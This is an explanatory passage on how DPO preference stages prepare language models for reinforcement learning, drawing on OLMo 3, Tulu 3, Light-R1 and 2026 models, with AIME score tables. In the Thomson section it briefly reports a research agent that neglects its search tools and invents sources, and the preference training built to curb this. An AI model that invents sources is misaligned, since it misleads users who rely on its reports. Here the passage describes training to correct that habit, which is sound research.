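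On both AIME tests, the DPO model had higher pass@k than the fine-tuned one at every $k$ up to 32, despite its lower entropy. This suggests that DPO prepared the model for RL and didn't just achieve some of RL's gains early. RL needs at least one right answer in a group to learn from a problem, so a model that can solve more problems at least occasionally has more to learn from. Tu and colleagues saw no such rise in pass@8 on MATH-500 when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own right and wrong solutions. The difference may be that a stronger model wrote OLMo's chosen responses, which could therefore contain methods new to the student. Karouzos and colleagues also found that DPO removed little of the answer diversity that fine-tuning had left in the Think version.

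Preference pairs can also prepare a model for RL by shortening its responses. For OLMo 3 Instruct, which answers without a separate reasoning trace, the developers filtered the chat pairs so that the two responses differed by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote less and did worse on maths than one trained on unfiltered pairs, but after RL it did better than the other model, and its RL training was steadier. The developers suspect, plausibly, that the shorter style made better use of RL's limit of 8,192 tokens per response. The checkpoint with the best scores after DPO therefore isn't necessarily the best one to use for RL.

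### Tülu 3 and Light-R1

The order of stages in OLMo 3 comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which also introduced the name RLVR. *Tulu 3* used DPO for the preference stage because PPO with a reward model scored about the same or slightly lower and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one. It then used PPO for RLVR, on about 30,000 prompts from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and from instructions that a program could check.

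RLVR was the last stage of that recipe and improved average scores only slightly. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 64.4 to 64.8, with gains of 3.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model's average rose from 75.9 to 76.0, and its GSM8K score stayed at 93.5%.

The developers also ran RLVR on GSM8K from a fine-tuned checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint. Both reached the same training reward, but the fine-tuned one had to move further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. The stronger starting model usually did better on the test, which suggests that the reward curve is a poor way to judge a starting point. The later OLMo experiment was similar and had a similar result, but with much longer solutions.

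Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Light-R1*, list fine-tuning, DPO and RL in the paper's subtitle, but no single model there went through all three. Their 32-billion-parameter model had two rounds of fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces, then DPO, then a merge of several checkpoints. Their 14-billion-parameter model started from one that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's traces and went from fine-tuning straight to GRPO:

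| Model | Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Before training | 16.6% | 13.6% |
| | Fine-tuning on 76,000 problems | 69.0% | 57.4% |
| | Fine-tuning on the 3,000 hardest | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| | DPO | 75.8% | 63.4% |
| | Merging | 76.6% | 64.6% |
| 14B | Before training | 69.7% | 50.2% |
| | Fine-tuning on the 3,000 hardest | 72.3% | 58.9% |
| | GRPO, about three passes | 74.0% | 60.2% |

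DPO raised one AIME score by 2.8 points and lowered the other by 0.9. Wen and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem, and their repeats of published evaluations differed from the originals by about one point, so the net gain is small but probably real. GRPO raised both scores, by 1.7 and 1.3 points, although neither had risen after its first pass. It ran for 42 hours on 128 A100s, whereas the entire recipe for the 32-billion-parameter DPO model cost about $1,000. The two methods were applied to different models at different points in training, so the scores can't be used to rank them. In both cases, fine-tuning on a few thousand hard problems raised the AIME 2025 score more than the stage that followed.

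The DPO pairs differed from OLMo's. The rejected responses were the model's own wrong solutions, some over 32,000 tokens long, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chosen ones. Wen and colleagues had previously used the model's own correct solutions, but found that a much stronger model's solutions worked better on hard problems. For single steps, however, Lai and colleagues found that text unlike the model's usual output worked worse. But if the model almost never solves a problem, there may be no correct solution of its own to choose.

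Most open recipes of that period used only some of these stages. According to *Olmo 3*, OpenThoughts3 and s1 stopped after fine-tuning, and SmolLM3 added preference tuning but no RL. DeepSeek-R1 combined fine-tuning and RL without a DPO stage. Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning used DPO before RL and improved at both stages, but there was no run without DPO, so its scores can't show whether DPO was necessary before RL.

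### Preference stages in 2026 models

Some developers still include a preference stage in 2026. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, describes distillation from a larger model, followed by one pass of offline DPO with length-normalised log-ratios, much like OLMo's. The developers then alternate between RL and short rounds of fine-tuning. The DPO stage did not prevent their RL from eventually becoming unstable, which they attribute to high learning rates and old samples. They also found that fine-tuning between RL runs added new abilities but disturbed the sampling behaviour that RL had taught. As a compromise, they averaged the weights from before and after each round of fine-tuning and continued RL from the result.

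*Thomson* (2026) uses DPO twice. After the first stage, the largest gains on general abilities were in multilingual tasks, reasoning, and safety and values, with small losses in coding and writing. The second stage prepares the model for RL as a research agent, which has to plan an investigation, search for evidence and write a report. The developers split finished research sessions into decision points, where the model's output determines what happens next, and build preference pairs at those points. They might mark searching before answering as better than answering from memory, or a well-sourced summary as better than a poorly sourced one. They wanted to stop the model from neglecting its tools and inventing sources.

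Using DPO first can also help an agent that never calls its search tool, which is a different reason from the one OLMo's developers give. Such an agent fails every attempt at a question that requires a search, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. A preference pair can teach the agent to search before it has tried to do so itself. On maths problems that a fine-tuned model already solves occasionally, RL doesn't need DPO to produce the first successes.
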